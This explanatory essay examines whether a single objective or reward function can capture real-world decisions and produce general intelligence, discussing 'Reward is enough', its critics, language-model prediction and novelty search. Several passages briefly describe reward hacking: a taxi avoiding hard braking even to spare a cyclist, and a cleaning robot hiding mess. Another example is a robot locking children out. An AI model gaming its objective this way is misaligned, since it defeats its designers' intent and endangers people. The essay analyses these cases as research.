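# Can a Single Objective Function Capture What Matters in Real-World Decisions?

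## What an objective function is, and what it would have to capture

An objective function is a rule that gives each outcome, or each course of action, one number. An optimiser, usually a computer program, searches for the action with the highest number (or the lowest, if the number measures something undesirable). Most decisions have no obvious number to use. One exception is a program that trades shares, for which the money gained or lost is a natural choice (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*).

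*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that maximising a single number in a rich enough environment could produce general intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) contested the assumption that a single number is sufficient. The two papers partly address different questions, and separating those questions requires defining the terms with some care.

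### The terms, with a taxi as the example

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, imagine an autonomous taxi that carries passengers between an airport and a university and must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Safety aside, the designers might deduct one point per minute and two points per kilowatt-hour. A motorway trip of 25 minutes and 6 kilowatt-hours then scores −37, and a trip through town of 32 minutes and 4 kilowatt-hours scores −40, so the taxi takes the motorway. If the designers deduct four points per kilowatt-hour instead, the scores become −49 and −48, and the taxi goes through town. Either set of penalties is a complete objective function for these two routes, but the taxi's choice depends on the energy penalty the designers picked.

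In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, the score arrives in instalments. The number at each step is the *reward*, and the learning program (the *agent*) tries to make the sum of its rewards as high as possible. Designers often discount that sum. They multiply each later reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that the total is

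r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the taxi receives −1 for each minute on the road except the last, when it drops the passenger off and receives +10. With γ at 0.9, a three-minute trip is worth −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, and a four-minute trip is worth 4.58. Without discounting, they are worth 8 and 7. Silver and colleagues include thumbs-up buttons and questionnaires among the possible sources of reward, so it need not come from a formula.

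The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that determines what it does in each situation. "Within two metres of a cyclist, slow to 15 kilometres an hour" would be part of one.

*Utility* is an older idea, from decision theory, and it concerns risk. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the expected value (the average, weighted by probability) ranks uncertain prospects in the same order as someone's preferences. For example, suppose a passenger will catch her flight only if her taxi ride takes less than 45 minutes. The ring road always takes 30 minutes. The short cut takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes the tenth time, so it is faster on average, at 24 minutes. If catching the flight has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of 0, the ring road has an expected utility of 1 and the short cut 0.9. A taxi that minimised average travel time would take the short cut,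 even though the passenger would prefer the ring road.

In that example, the passenger has the preferences, but the taxi receives the reward. Bowling and colleagues treat this as a distinct setting, in which a designer has the goal, a separate agent pursues it, and the designer may observe things the agent cannot.

The sums above left out safety, which is hard to score directly because serious crashes are too rare for the taxi to learn much from them. The operator might instead count how often the taxi brakes hard. This count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that an optimiser maximises or minimises in place of what people want.

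A *decision-relevant variable* is a feature of the world that, if it were different, would change which action is best by the decision-maker's own standards. Ice on the bridge is relevant when choosing the taxi's route, while the colour of the seats is not, though it may be relevant when the operator buys the car.

### What other people would add to the list

Safety, timeliness and energy use are only some of the things that matter in a taxi journey. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe an ordinary journey from the traveller's side and include travel time, cost, comfort and reliability. A passenger, a cyclist on the same road and the company that runs the taxi could each add more. The entries below are illustrations, not a complete list.

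| Who | Variable | A choice it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | When check-in closes | Whether to prefer the predictable route to the quicker one |
| Passenger | Motion sickness | Whether to avoid the winding road |
| Passenger | How deserted the drop-off point is at night | Which entrance to stop at |
| Cyclist | The gap the taxi leaves when it overtakes | Whether to pass now or wait behind |
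| Cyclist | Whether she can tell what the taxi is about to do | How early to signal and slow down |
| Cyclist | Whether the cycle lane stays clear | Where to let the passenger out |
| Operator | Wear on the battery | How quickly to recharge |
| Operator | Where the next fare is likely to be | Where to wait after the trip |
| Operator | Legal liability in fog | Whether to run the trip at all |

Unlike the variables in the other rows, the cyclist's enter the objective only if somebody else includes them, because she is neither a customer nor involved in designing the taxi.

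Lists like this grow quickly. Hayes and colleagues cite an analysis of military purchasing that considers about seventeen objectives for a single tank. Length alone is not an argument against an objective function, because the function can take any number of variables and only its output has to be a single number.

### What makes a decision messy

People who doubt that one function can cover real decisions often call those decisions messy, which can mean at least five things. Outcomes may be open-ended, as on a trip to the airport, where nobody can list beforehand everything that might happen. Observation may be partial, as when a parked van hides a cyclist. Circumstances or wishes may change. Hayes and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of change, since a traveller with an important meeting may want a different balance even if the roads are the same as yesterday. Several people may bear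 the consequences. And there may be no agreed final score like the one the rules of Go provide at the end of every game.

Silver and colleagues could accept some of this without changing their position. Their definition of an environment allows for partial observation, such as a taxi that cannot see round corners, as well as change over time and other agents. However, their framework treats those other agents as part of the environment. The cyclist is then something for the taxi to predict and influence, and her interests count only so far as the reward includes them.

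The missing score is a deeper difficulty because the framework defines the problem as already including a reward signal. Silver and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that a person can supply the reward by rating results, which helps when people can recognise a good result but can't define one. In the taxi example, someone would still have to decide whose ratings to use, since the passenger who caught her plane and the cyclist who ended up in the hedge would rate the ride differently.

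### Four questions

Disputes about objective functions tend to slide between four questions:

1. *Generation*: would maximising the objective produce general abilities?
2. *Representation*: does any single function rank the outcomes correctly?
3. *Specification*: can anyone write that function down, or get a machine to learn it?
4. *Robustness*: does the function still rank outcomes correctly once an optimiser searches for high scores?

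Suppose the operator rewards the taxi only for the fares it collects. On the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues, this might be enough to produce intelligence, since collecting ever more fares in a city full of people takes perception, planning and some skill at anticipating what others will do. They suggest that intelligence may emerge under a wide range of rewards. If so, a bad objective may produce abilities as well as a good one does, and the taxi could learn to drive superbly while routinely squeezing cyclists into the kerb. A taxi with a faultless objective might still learn too slowly to be useful, because Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience an agent needs.

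Whether an objective function can represent preferences depends on whose they are and what form they take. If a passenger can compare any two trips, including their risks, and her comparisons satisfy certain axioms of consistency, a suitable function exists even if she cares about several things. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that a fixed rule can likewise combine an animal's many drives into one number, and that the difficulty lies in goals that require an average to meet a minimum. The company operating the passenger's service has a goal of this kind if it wants the most punctual service that keeps the expected number of collisions below a limit, so a single function may capture her preferences but not the company's.

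Even when an objective function exists, it can be a poor tool. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that large planning problems should be handled without reward functions, because maximising reward makes solutions hard to interpret and narrows the range of solutions available.

The passenger's function is hard to specify because, even where it exists, nobody knows what it is, including her. Hayes and colleagues describe how engineers usually work by trial and error. They attach rewards and penalties to events, train the agent, watch what it does, and change the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. In a study in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), fourteen robotics experts wrote reward functions for simplified driving tasks over four rounds, aiming for the driving they themselves preferred. The researchers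 had no true reward function to compare the results with, so they counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. A high count can reveal a bad reward function, but even an expert whose function led to few violations may not have got the driving they wanted.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies eight sanity checks to the reward functions in nineteen publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and finds several recurring faults. This is good evidence that experts write flawed objectives, but no evidence that a sound one does not exist. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) rightly lists the difficulty of crafting a reward separately from the possibility that rewards cannot express the goal.

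Suppose that, across all the trips the operator's fleet has ever made, a lower count of hard braking went with safer driving. A manager might use the count to compare last month's trips without doing any harm. But an optimiser searches among all the policies within its reach, including ones that no taxi has ever followed, and one way to get a perfect count is never to brake hard, even to avoid hitting someone. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores high on the objective as written but fails at what its designer wanted. *Agent-centric learning* gives the example of a cleaning robot that hides the mess instead of collecting it. A function that ranked every possible outcome correctly would remain reliable under any amount of search. But people can check a function only on cases they have seen or thought of, and a strong optimiser may settle on a case outside those, so robustness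 has to be considered separately.

### Two hypotheses with similar names

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single received number, called reward. Silver, Sutton and colleagues proposed the *reward-is-enough hypothesis*, which holds that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They warn in a footnote against confusing the two. The first is about how goals can be represented and the second is about how abilities arise, so either could be true without the other. An automated taxi might acquire every human ability by learning to maximise fares, even if some human goals can't be expressed as a single number. It might also learn only to drive, even if every goal can be expressed that way.

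The hypotheses share the assumption that a reward is a scalar, that is, a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* answers the charge of attacking a straw man by pointing to the passage in which Silver and colleagues define reward this way. The hypotheses are also linked by the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues observe that anyone who accepts both that definition and Sutton's hypothesis has to conclude that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

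## The argument that maximising one reward is enough for general intelligence

Researchers have often set a separate goal for each ability. A vision program learns to label objects, a language program learns to parse sentences, and someone then has to make them work together. Silver and colleagues proposed that maximising reward alone could produce all these abilities as by-products.

Their first example is a squirrel whose only aim is to minimise its hunger. It has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other animals about their location so that the nuts are not stolen. Their second example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, perhaps as judged by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. The robot has to recognise dirty utensils and recall where they are. It also does better if it can follow conversation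 well enough to predict the next mess, and can encourage young children to make less mess.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a rich environment, collecting as much reward as possible takes many different abilities.
2. Whatever maximises reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities.
3. An agent that learns by trial and error can find behaviour of this kind.
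4. So a powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment would be generally intelligent.

The authors define general intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve a variety of goals in different contexts. An animal that pursues one reward throughout its life still has to forage, fight and flee. They expect that an artificial agent with a goal as simple as keeping its battery charged would also have to achieve a variety of goals, provided its experience is varied enough.

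The first two premises do not depend on the third, which Silver and colleagues call a conjecture. The first two premises could be true of an ideal agent that nobody knows how to build, and they would still be of interest because they would explain why abilities exist. For example, the aim of not being eaten explains why an animal would need to tell crocodiles from logs.

### Where the difficulty lies

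None of the premises specifies a particular reward. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives one point for each round pebble it collects, to show how little the choice of reward may matter. To do this well, the agent may need to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand tides and persuade people to help. Later it may need to quarry stone and shape new pebbles, invent machinery, or build a corporation. Silver and colleagues conclude that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward, and they offer the example as an answer to people who think that only a carefully constructed reward could produce general intelligence.

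On the view of Silver and colleagues, a suitable reward is easy to find, since even one for collecting pebbles would do. The hard parts are an environment that calls for every ability and a learner that can acquire them. If they are right, replacing the pebbles with acorns would make little difference, but moving the learner from the coast to an empty room would prevent it from developing general intelligence. Their claim is easy to confuse with a stronger one, that the right objective is the missing piece and general intelligence would follow quickly once somebody found it. If that were true, a laboratory with ordinary training environments and learning methods might succeed next week by finding the right formula. Silver and colleagues do not say that general intelligence would arrive quickly.

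This robustness has limits. An agent that receives the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn. A squirrel that lives beside a full bird feeder can stay satisfied without planning or bluffing, though in a hard winter it would need both. Hunger can also be fully satisfied, whereas the pebble collector can always gain by collecting one more. These cases don't refute the claim, which is only that many rewards would work. But they show that an environment is rich only in relation to a reward, and that the number of obstacles between the agent and that reward is what matters.

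### Whether a rich environment takes rich abilities

Moss and bacteria thrive in the same woods as the squirrel without planning anything, so simple organisms can evidently live in a complex environment.

The authors' definitions provide part of a reply. They count an agent's body as part of its environment, so moss, which has neither eyes nor paws, faces a different problem from the squirrel even under the same tree. The premise is also about getting as much reward as possible, which is harder than just surviving. But if the body belongs to the environment, anyone who builds an artificial agent has to provide suitable senses and means of action as well as an interesting world.

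Silver and colleagues support the premise by pointing to the variety of circumstances an agent might face. An early human, for example, might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might have faced locusts, war or blindness. They argue that no agent can hold all the knowledge such lives could require, so it has to learn what its own circumstances demand. This is a good argument for learning in general, but a weaker one for any particular ability, such as language. Understanding a warning can help an agent avoid harm, and negotiating for food may help it eat better, but only if it has somebody to talk to, unlike a pebble collector alone on its beach.

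"Reward is Enough" accepts that the friends, teachers and libraries an agent encounters will shape its abilities. It argues that some form of intelligence would emerge whatever these details were, because human brains acquire sophisticated abilities in every culture. But every human culture includes language and other people, so the comparison is little evidence of how far a learner would get without them.

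### What a maximiser would have and a good learner might lack

The second premise is nearly true by definition, since an agent that obtains the highest possible reward must have any ability that doing so requires. It is harder to know whether a particular ability is required. The kitchen robot might keep its floor spotless by locking the children out, and never learn to charm them. *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, a 2021 workshop reply by Alexander, makes the same point about designers who expect an agent to need some intermediate skill. A smart enough agent may find a way to do without it, much as learning programs have exploited bugs in video games. Silver and colleagues could answer that finding such a way also takes intelligence. That would protect their general conclusion but undermine predictions about which abilities will appear.

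An agent can also score well without maximising its reward. Suppose the robot can earn 100 points a day: 80 for washing what is in the sink, 12 for scrubbing burnt pans, 5 for overhearing that guests are coming and clearing the worktop in time, and 3 for persuading the children to tidy up. A robot that only washes and scrubs scores 92 without understanding any language. It might never improve on that, because it would have to learn a good deal of language before it earned another point.

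Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that an agent that can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its reward must eventually develop whatever abilities its environment repeatedly requires. The argument depends mainly on the agent being able to keep improving. A learner stuck at 92, because no small change to its behaviour helps, doesn't meet that condition. Their agents also have limited memory and must act in real time. Within those limits, the best available policy might be to devote all of the agent's memory and time to scrubbing and none to language.

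So the argument assumes an agent that can maximise reward. The authors openly define a good agent by how well it does this, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", and leave how best to do so to the rest of the field. This does little to weaken their hypothesis as an account of what intelligence is for, but it means that a plan for building an intelligent machine this way depends mostly on the third premise.

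### Whether the thesis is empty

For any behaviour, somebody can write down a reward that the behaviour maximises. A stone on the beach, for example, maximises a reward of one point for every second it lies still. The hypothesis would therefore be true but useless if it meant only that a suitable reward exists for every intelligent act.

Silver and colleagues grant that a designer can induce an ability by rewarding it directly, for instance with a point for each grammatical sentence. They say their hypothesis is much stronger, namely that abilities arise in the pursuit of rewards that nobody chose for that purpose. They have some small-scale evidence for this. Robot arms rewarded for successful grips learned to separate objects from one another, adjust their grip and track moving objects, and the game-playing program AlphaZero learned a range of tactics when rewarded only for winning.

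This answer works because it makes it possible for the hypothesis to be false. A pebble collector might train for a century and never learn to persuade anybody. But the hypothesis is still hard to test. With animals, an observer can pick the reward after seeing the behaviour, and "Reward is enough" itself suggests satiation, long survival, freedom from pain and reproductive success as rewards for the same squirrel. With machines, if an expected ability fails to appear, anyone can blame a poor environment or a weak learner. A fair test would have to fix the reward, the environment and the learner beforehand, and name the abilities that should emerge.

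### How long the learning would take

Trial and error can be impractically slow when rewards are rare. If the kitchen robot earns nothing until it has taken twelve steps in the right order, and it chooses at random from ten options at each step, it will need a trillion attempts on average. At one attempt a second, that would take nearly 32,000 years.

Real learners do not search so blindly, and Silver and colleagues describe several ways an agent can get more guidance than the reward alone provides. One is to estimate the *value* of each situation, meaning the reward the agent can expect from then on. Suppose rinsing a soapy cup earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.9. Once the robot has done this, it can learn that having a soapy cup in the sink is worth 1, that holding a dirty cup over the sink, one step earlier, is worth 0.9, and that standing next to a dirty cup, a step before that,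 is worth 0.81. It can then aim for higher-value situations well before the reward arrives. The agent can also learn to predict observations and use the predictions for planning, or watch others, as a baby watches its mother.

Value estimates do not help the robot reach its first success, because until some reward arrives it has nothing to pass back to earlier situations. Prediction helps more, since the robot can learn from every observation, but even a robot that can perfectly predict what will happen in its kitchen still has to find out what earns points there. The authors say that how fast an agent learns will depend on the environment, the learning method and the assumptions built into the agent, and that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails.

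Silver and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn enough from recordings of experts alone. A large collection of data on squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester, while an agent that acts for itself can investigate what it most needs to know at the time. This is a reason to think that some problems require interaction, but not that interaction will be practical.

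Animals are the most impressive learners in nature, but they do not start from nothing. A new-born gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. "Reward is enough" acknowledges that such knowledge has to be innate, and it attributes the initial state of a human baby's brain to evolution. Evolution can itself count as a search for high reward, with reproductive success as the reward, but it worked on whole populations over an immense period. Animals therefore show that trial and error can achieve a lot from a well-prepared start. The designers of an artificial agent would need either to supply that preparation or to run a search large enough to replace it.

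### Whether people could design the learner

Even if some possible learner would become generally intelligent by maximising reward, people might be unable to design it. Alexander treats whether they could as a separate question, and also asks whether reinforcement learning could produce an agent that designs reinforcement learning agents. People design such agents, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to as well. He uses "design" in the ordinary sense of writing the code for a new agent, so an agent that only updates its own behaviour doesn't count. The yes-or-no answers to the two questions give four cases.

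| | People can design good enough learners | People cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning can learn to design learners | Strong evidence for the conjecture | Not a practical path for people, whether or not it is a path |
| Reinforcement learning cannot | Reward is not enough for at least one human ability | Not a practical path for people, whether or not it is a path |

Alexander does not claim to know which case is the real one. He objects that Silver and colleagues discuss abilities such as perception, language and imitation, and then conclude that reward is enough for everything within human reach. Listing abilities one at a time would never cover them all, because if agents can learn chess, they should also be able to design agents that learn chess, then design agents that design such agents, and so on without end.

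This reading is a little unfair, because the authors also argue more generally that a good learner will acquire any ability its environment keeps requiring. A pebble collector with a large enough business might find that it needed to build learning machines. Alexander can still reply with his earlier point about shortcuts. Nobody can be sure that the collector would need such machines, so the only safe way to encourage the ability is to reward it directly. But an agent that earned a point for each program it designed would do best to produce simple ones as fast as possible, so the environment would need some way to measure how good they were.

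Alexander also questions whether the human world literally is a reinforcement learning environment. If it is, and people are reinforcement learning agents within it, the conjecture is trivially true. But the standard framework has only one agent, while the world has billions of people. It is also unclear whether the punishment for touching a hot stove arrives when the finger meets the metal, when the signal reaches the brain, or when the brain has interpreted it. Alexander compares the framework to Newtonian physics, a useful approximation that has made many successful predictions but fails in cases that nobody had thought to try. Silver and colleagues do not need the literal claim if an approximation is good enough for building machines, but they then need some reason to think that the approximation holds for the abilities they have not examined.

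### What the agent would want

Even if all these objections fail and the argument is sound, it gives no reason to expect that the resulting agent wants what people want, as with the taxi that cares only about fares. If many different rewards lead to similar abilities, an observer could not infer an agent's goals from its intelligence. The pebble collector might become an accomplished engineer and negotiator and still value a beach only for its pebbles.

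A reward-maximising agent's understanding of people would not be reassuring either. Silver and colleagues see an advantage in such an agent's ability to benefit from other agents' mistakes, whereas the usual game-theoretic solution would prepare for opponents who make none. Their examples of purposeful language include a salesperson who learns to talk in whatever way sells most. An agent with these skills could use them for its customers or against them, depending on its reward.

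An objective that works well for producing abilities may therefore be one that nobody would want pursued. Even if everyone accepted the argument, they could still disagree about whether a single number can adequately represent several goals (Vamplew and colleagues think it can't) and whether people could adjust the reward as they go (Silver and Sutton proposed this in 2025).

### Ineffable Intelligence

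David Silver is now trying to put the third premise into practice. He left Google DeepMind and became a director of a new London company, Ineffable Intelligence, in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and calls this the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. The investors include Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia, Google and the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank that put in $20 million. The UK government's Sovereign AI Fund also invested, though the government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* does not give the amount.

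In June the company chose Google Cloud to provide its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had taken on six people it calls cofounders. Four came from Google DeepMind, and Kahn notes that three of those four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II.

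Ineffable Intelligence's stated aim is to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Writing for Sequoia, an investor in the company, Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that there will be no pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of existing text. Silver considers language models limited because they are built on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. The same article describes world models, internal simulations an agent uses to predict the consequences of its actions, as central to his vision.

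This plan is stricter than the 2021 argument requires. Silver and colleagues allowed their agent to learn from any teachers and libraries in its environment, and to pick up skills by watching others. If a learner without human data proved too slow, the original hypothesis could still be true, because the lack of that data might be the cause. If the learner succeeded, the third premise would have much better support than it has now. The company would also need environments rich enough to require the abilities it hopes to see, and little is public about those environments.

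FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a set of forecasts written some time after June 2026, found that the company had published no paper, benchmark result, demonstration or timetable. Nothing seems to have appeared by early October. This is not unusual for a new AI laboratory. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 founded over two years, of which only slightly more than half had published any code.

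FutureSearch gives February 2028 as its median date for the company's first public result, with an 80 per cent range from February 2027 to June 2030. It thinks the result is most likely to come from games or simulated environments (33 per cent), followed by mathematics (18 per cent). These are one forecaster's estimates, based partly on the backgrounds of the people the company has hired. Another success in games would add to the kind of evidence Silver and colleagues already had in 2021. They described their examples then as far narrower than the environments that natural intelligence faces.

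## The search for an objective that produces general abilities

Silver and colleagues expect that almost any reward would produce general abilities, given a rich enough environment. Other researchers think the choice of objective matters more and have proposed particular ones. The most successful so far is predicting the next word of a text, the objective language models are first trained on.

### Predicting the next word

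At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training adjusts the model to lower its average penalty, or *loss*:

L = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N) / N

N is the number of words, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. A word given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a word given a low probability adds a lot. The loss is measured in bits, and Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* explains a bit as one yes-or-no question that an equivalent model would need answered to arrive at the word.

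A language model might give the last three words of "Anna missed her flight because her taxi was late" probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Its losses on those words are 2, 1 and 4 bits, an average of 2.33. A second model gives "taxi" and "was" the same probabilities, but has learned enough about why people miss flights to give "late" a probability of 1/4. Its losses are 2, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 1.67. The second model gained its knowledge about flights as a by-product of learning to predict text.

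*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from 2020, describes roughly what a model picks up as its loss falls:

| Bits per character | What the model's text is like |
|---|---|
| 8 | Random characters |
| About 5 | Letters and spaces turn up about as often as in English |
| 3 to 4 | Real words and punctuation, but no sense |
| Under 3 | Words on the same topic appear together |
| About 2 | Sentences begin to make sense |
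| 1 to 2 | Passages sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | The level that people reach when they predict text |

Most of the fall in loss comes early, from crude regularities such as how often the letter *e* appears, and later gains are much smaller. In the essay's example sentence, Janelle eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random incurs a loss of one bit on that word, or less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Mistakes such as forgetting after ten sentences that someone in the story has died add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Once a model has learned the easy regularities, it can lower its loss further only by learning things like these, along with arithmetic, cause and effect, and what the people in a story are trying to do.

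Such tiny gains can still matter in practice. Interconnects gives the example of a 1,000-step process. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole process succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 99.99 per cent increases that to about 90 per cent.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the argument logically impeccable but raises serious doubts about it. A model might need more text than exists, or might absorb facts without ever learning to reason. Like the example of the reward-maximising kitchen robot, the argument describes an ideal that training might never come close to. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, removed some of the doubt. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so.

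The loss is also an imprecise measure of ability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging over so many words hides useful information, and that no simple formula can predict performance on every task from the average. If two models both have a loss of 1.67, one might still be much better at pronouns and the other at arithmetic.

Even a perfect predictor would have limits. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) disputes a claim that some people used to make. They reasoned that a good enough predictor has to learn mathematics, because "9" should follow "5 + 4 =", and that it should likewise be able to complete "The solution to alignment is:" with a real solution. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.) But *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that next-word prediction amounts to matching the distribution of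 the training text, mistakes included. Suppose 70 per cent of texts answer a question correctly and 30 per cent give the same wrong answer. A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 2.00 bits for a model that assigns them 0.99 and 0.01, so training would favour the model that repeats the mistake.

When a text poses an unsolved problem, the best prediction of what comes next is whatever people would be likely to write, which probably isn't a solution. Some texts record discoveries, and predicting the measurements in a physics paper would take knowledge the physicists didn't have when they began. But such texts are a tiny part of a model's training data, so they contribute very little to its loss.

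### Amodei's seven ingredients

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, treats the objective as one requirement among several. In February 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever techniques matter little compared with seven ingredients:

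1. the amount of computing power
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
4. the length of training
5. an objective function that can keep scaling up
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the calculations numerically stable.

Amodei's two examples of a suitable objective are next-word prediction and reinforcement learning towards a goal, with a reward that may come from an automatic check or from people's judgements. Because two such different functions both qualify, his hypothesis does not depend on finding one right objective. Either objective would achieve little without the other six ingredients.

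His main evidence comes from two early OpenAI models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of fiction and generalized poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2, which learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, had broader abilities. It was also much larger, so it is unclear how much the broader data contributed. But the improvement didn't come from a better objective, since both models had the same one. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow a similar course, moving from narrow training on mathematics competitions to training on a wide variety of tasks, and his company's plans depend on his being right.

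*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* also lists the objective as one of several obstacles, along with data, computing infrastructure and training settings. It argues that models began to improve smoothly with size once researchers had dealt with each obstacle well enough that none held back the others. If so, whichever obstacle they dealt with last would have seemed decisive, even if it was no more important than the rest.

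### The brain as a collection of objectives

Language models learn from trillions of words, far more than any person hears or reads. Amodei suspects that this difference doesn't matter much. He argues that people start with what evolution has given them, while a language model starts from random numbers, so its training also has to provide some of what evolution gave people. Another possibility is that people learn from fewer words because their brains have better objectives.

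Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, proposed that the brain optimises many *cost functions*, which are objectives that a learner tries to minimise. They suggested that these functions differ between brain areas and change as the brain develops. One area might reduce movement errors while another reduces surprise at what the eyes see. They also proposed that the brain has specialised structures suited to different problems, so their explanation does not rest on objectives alone.

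Marblestone and colleagues argue that a general-purpose learner would have no reason to learn what a person needs to know in the order they need it. Evolution could solve this by building in a sequence of objectives. A duckling first learns what its parent looks like, then uses that image to set targets that help it learn other skills, such as foraging. In a human infant, a brain area might start by detecting two dots above a line, a crude sign of a face. Later objectives could train it to tell expressions apart. Genes may be able to specify a few objectives like these much more easily than a finished ability to read faces.

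Adam Marblestone developed the idea in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a December 2025 interview with Patel. He suspects that AI researchers have neglected objectives because they like mathematically simple ones. He draws on a theory by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, which divides the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex, and a part that steers the first with innate reactions.

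According to the theory, if something small and dark scuttles towards a child, the steering part of her brain makes her flinch and gives her a negative reward. Other neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learn to predict the flinch just before it happens. These neurons can draw on everything the cortex has learned, so in time the word "spider" may be enough to set them off. Evolution only had to produce a crude detector, and the child's learning extends the response to things evolution could not have built a detector for, such as a friend's warning.

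Marblestone's main evidence is that maps of the mouse brain show many more kinds of cell in the steering regions than in the cortex, as one would expect if genes wired up many special-purpose reactions there. Patel adds that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, and that a thousand one-line reward rules would fit in it easily. Both points are suggestive, though Marblestone himself repeatedly says that he doesn't know. The steering regions also regulate the body, which may explain much of their variety, and a small genome could equally well encode a good learning method with one simple objective.

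Even if he is right, reproductive success may still count as the single objective behind all the others. The theory more strongly challenges the idea that a simple objective would let a learner get as much as a child does from equally little experience.

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Patel he had read about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions influence a person's *value function*, the running estimate of future reward that assigned value to a soapy cup in the kitchen robot example. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong, and emotions may provide similar warnings in everyday life.

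This is one case, told from memory, and the damage may have affected more than the man's emotions. He had also learned to speak and solve puzzles before he lost his emotions. His story suggests that people need emotions to use their abilities well, but it is little evidence that they need emotions to acquire those abilities. Sutskever says a value function would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that developers could get the same results more slowly without one. He thinks a more fundamental problem is that models generalise much worse than people.

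### Searching without the goal

An objective can describe a goal well and still be a poor guide to reaching it. Lehman and Stanley (2011) demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controls each robot by turning its sensor readings into movements. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the networks with the best scores, copies them with random changes, and tests the copies.

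The obvious way to score a robot is by how close it finishes to the goal. But a dead end could stop two metres short of the goal, behind a wall, while the only open route begins by leading away from it. A robot stuck in the dead end would then score better than one that had followed the open route and stopped 15 metres from the goal, so the algorithm would discard the robots that were making progress. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) quotes Lehman and Stanley, who call an objective deceptive when it misleads a search "by actively pointing the wrong way".

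Their alternative, *novelty search*, rewards robots for ending up somewhere new:

1. Each robot explores the maze for a fixed time, and the program records where it finishes.
2. The program compares this endpoint with those of the other robots and with an archive of earlier endpoints. The robot's novelty is its average distance from the nearest ones.
3. If the novelty is above a threshold, the endpoint joins the archive.
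4. The most novel robots become the parents of the next generation.
5. The search ends when a robot reaches the goal.

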